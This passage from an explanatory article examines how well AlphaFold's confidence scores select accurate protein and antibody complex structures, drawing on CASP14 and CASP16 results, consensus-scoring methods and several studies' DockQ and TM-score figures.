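Selecting structures by the AlphaFold score also lost less accuracy than any method entered in CASP14's own selection test. But without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold's predictions for the 133 proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. This fits the energy hypothesis, which predicts that AlphaFold can rank good structures highly even when it can't find them itself.

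Roney and Ovchinnikov then used the score to guide a search. One copy of AlphaFold generated shapes, a second copy scored them, and gradient steps changed the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. Some searches ended at inaccurate shapes, but these had low confidence, so the failures could be identified from the score.

### Two hundred samples per antibody

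These candidates varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than AlphaFold's own samples. In *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026) generated 200 AlphaFold 3 structures for each of 110 complexes that were not in its training data. Single samples had an average DockQ of 0.29. Choosing the most confident of the 200 raised this to 0.37, about a third of the possible gain, since always choosing the best would have given 0.52.

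The table compares several scores on the same structures. The oracle's value is slightly higher here because it comes from the full set of 200, without resampling.

| Score used to choose | DockQ of the chosen structure | Rank correlation, all complexes together | Rank correlation within a complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's ranking confidence | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| ipTM alone | 0.370 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
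| ipSAE, a revised ipTM | 0.353 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ranking formula with the true errors | 0.511 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| true DockQ (oracle) | 0.544 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AlphaFold's confidence score is good at identifying easy complexes but poor at ranking the candidate structures for a given complex. To find out why, Fromm and colleagues replaced the predicted errors in the score's formula with the true ones. The top-scoring candidates were then nearly as good as the oracle's choices, so the weakness is in the error estimates, not the formula. For one complex, AlphaFold gave almost the same error estimates for a good structure (DockQ 0.69) and a wrong one (DockQ 0.04).

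A consensus score, the average DockQ between a structure and 20 others chosen at random, ranked the structures no better than confidence did. On hard complexes, the samples place the antibody in many different positions, so no position has a majority.

CASP16, held in 2024, gave a similar result on eight antibody and nanobody complexes (nanobodies are small antibody fragments). Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, generated 5,000 AlphaFold 3 structures for each complex. For five of the complexes, at least one structure had a DockQ of 0.49 or higher, but choosing by ipTM picked such a structure for only two.

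The best group on these complexes, kozakovvajda, had an acceptable first choice for five of the eight. It generated billions of possible arrangements with a traditional docking program, which fits two protein shapes together, and refined the best ones. It still ranked the final candidates by AlphaFold's confidence, so its advantage probably came largely from having better candidates.

### Choosing from thousands of models at CASP16

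Each CASP entrant can submit five structures and must name a first choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's first choice for protein complexes was the best of its five only 25% of the time, when chance would give 20%. This measure is harsh if the five are nearly identical. The group PEZYFoldings managed 58% by feeding its AlphaFold 2 structures into a retrained copy of the network, which returned a refined structure and a new confidence. It combined the confidences as

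original confidence · (1 − s) + new confidence · s

where s is the LDDT similarity between the original and refined structures. If the original confidence is 90, the new one is 60 and s is 0.8, the result is 66.

CASP16 also included a separate selection contest. For most targets, entrants received 8,040 structures that another group had made with AlphaFold 2 and had to pick the best five. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) report in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* that most entrants did better than selection by AlphaFold's own confidence on single chains and on complexes of identical chains, but selection by confidence did better than the entrants on complexes of different chains.

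Even the best choice by any entrant had an average true rank of 147 by TM-score, or 62 by DockQ. These ranks exaggerate how poor the choices were, because many structures were almost equally good. On single chains where the candidates differed substantially, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) puts the median loss of the best independent methods at about 0.05 LDDT.

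A separately trained scorer, *ORIGAMI* (2026), later had average losses of 0.021 to 0.025 on structures that two CASP16 entrants submitted. Each entrant submitted only a few structures, so the possible loss was much smaller than in a pool of thousands.

### When consensus works and when it fails

Consensus did much better at CASP16 when the structures came from many different groups. Fadini and colleagues scored each structure by its average similarity to all the others, and only a few of the specialized methods beat this simple baseline, all of which also used some form of consensus. Outside a contest, though, people rarely have dozens of groups' predictions for the same protein.

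*Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) describes how several entrants chose among structures. The two best entrants on complexes of identical chains, both from the MULTICOM group, first used AlphaFold's confidence to reduce the thousands of structures to 200. One then chose the structures most similar to the rest, and the other combined similarity with two learned scores. On complexes of different chains, the same two entrants came only 21st and 18th. MULTICOM thinks this is probably because its similarity measures mainly reflected the overall fold and so could miss errors in how the chains fit together.

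Consensus failed on T1218o, a pair of bacterial toxin molecules. The largest cluster was wrong, and the structure ranked first by MULTICOM's similarity score had a TM-score 0.635 below the best available. Most CASP16 entrants relied on AlphaFold, whose predictions for this pair had a DockQ near zero, so many groups could make the same mistake. The best structures came from docking programs.

MULTICOM also tested a neural network that compares structures drawn evenly from large and small clusters. For one nanobody complex, the network cut the loss from 0.377 to 0.003 by finding a good structure in a smaller cluster. Over all targets, however, the average loss was almost unchanged, at 0.122 compared with 0.123.

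Selecting by confidence failed on T1249v1, a viral protein that can take two different shapes. One entrant's program generated both, but AlphaFold gave the required shape lower confidence, so none of the five structures the program kept as references had that shape. The entrant then ranked the contest's structures by similarity to these references and chose one with a TM-score of 0.377, although one with 0.979 was available.

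David Shortle, who worked on the 1998 clustering study, had the best combined ranking over the three types of target in the selection contest, though the leading entrants' scores were close. This time he used a statistical energy, without clustering or a neural network. He compared eight features of each structure, such as overlapping atoms and hydrogen bonds, with their frequencies in high-quality experimental structures. He ranked the candidates on each feature and added up the ranks.
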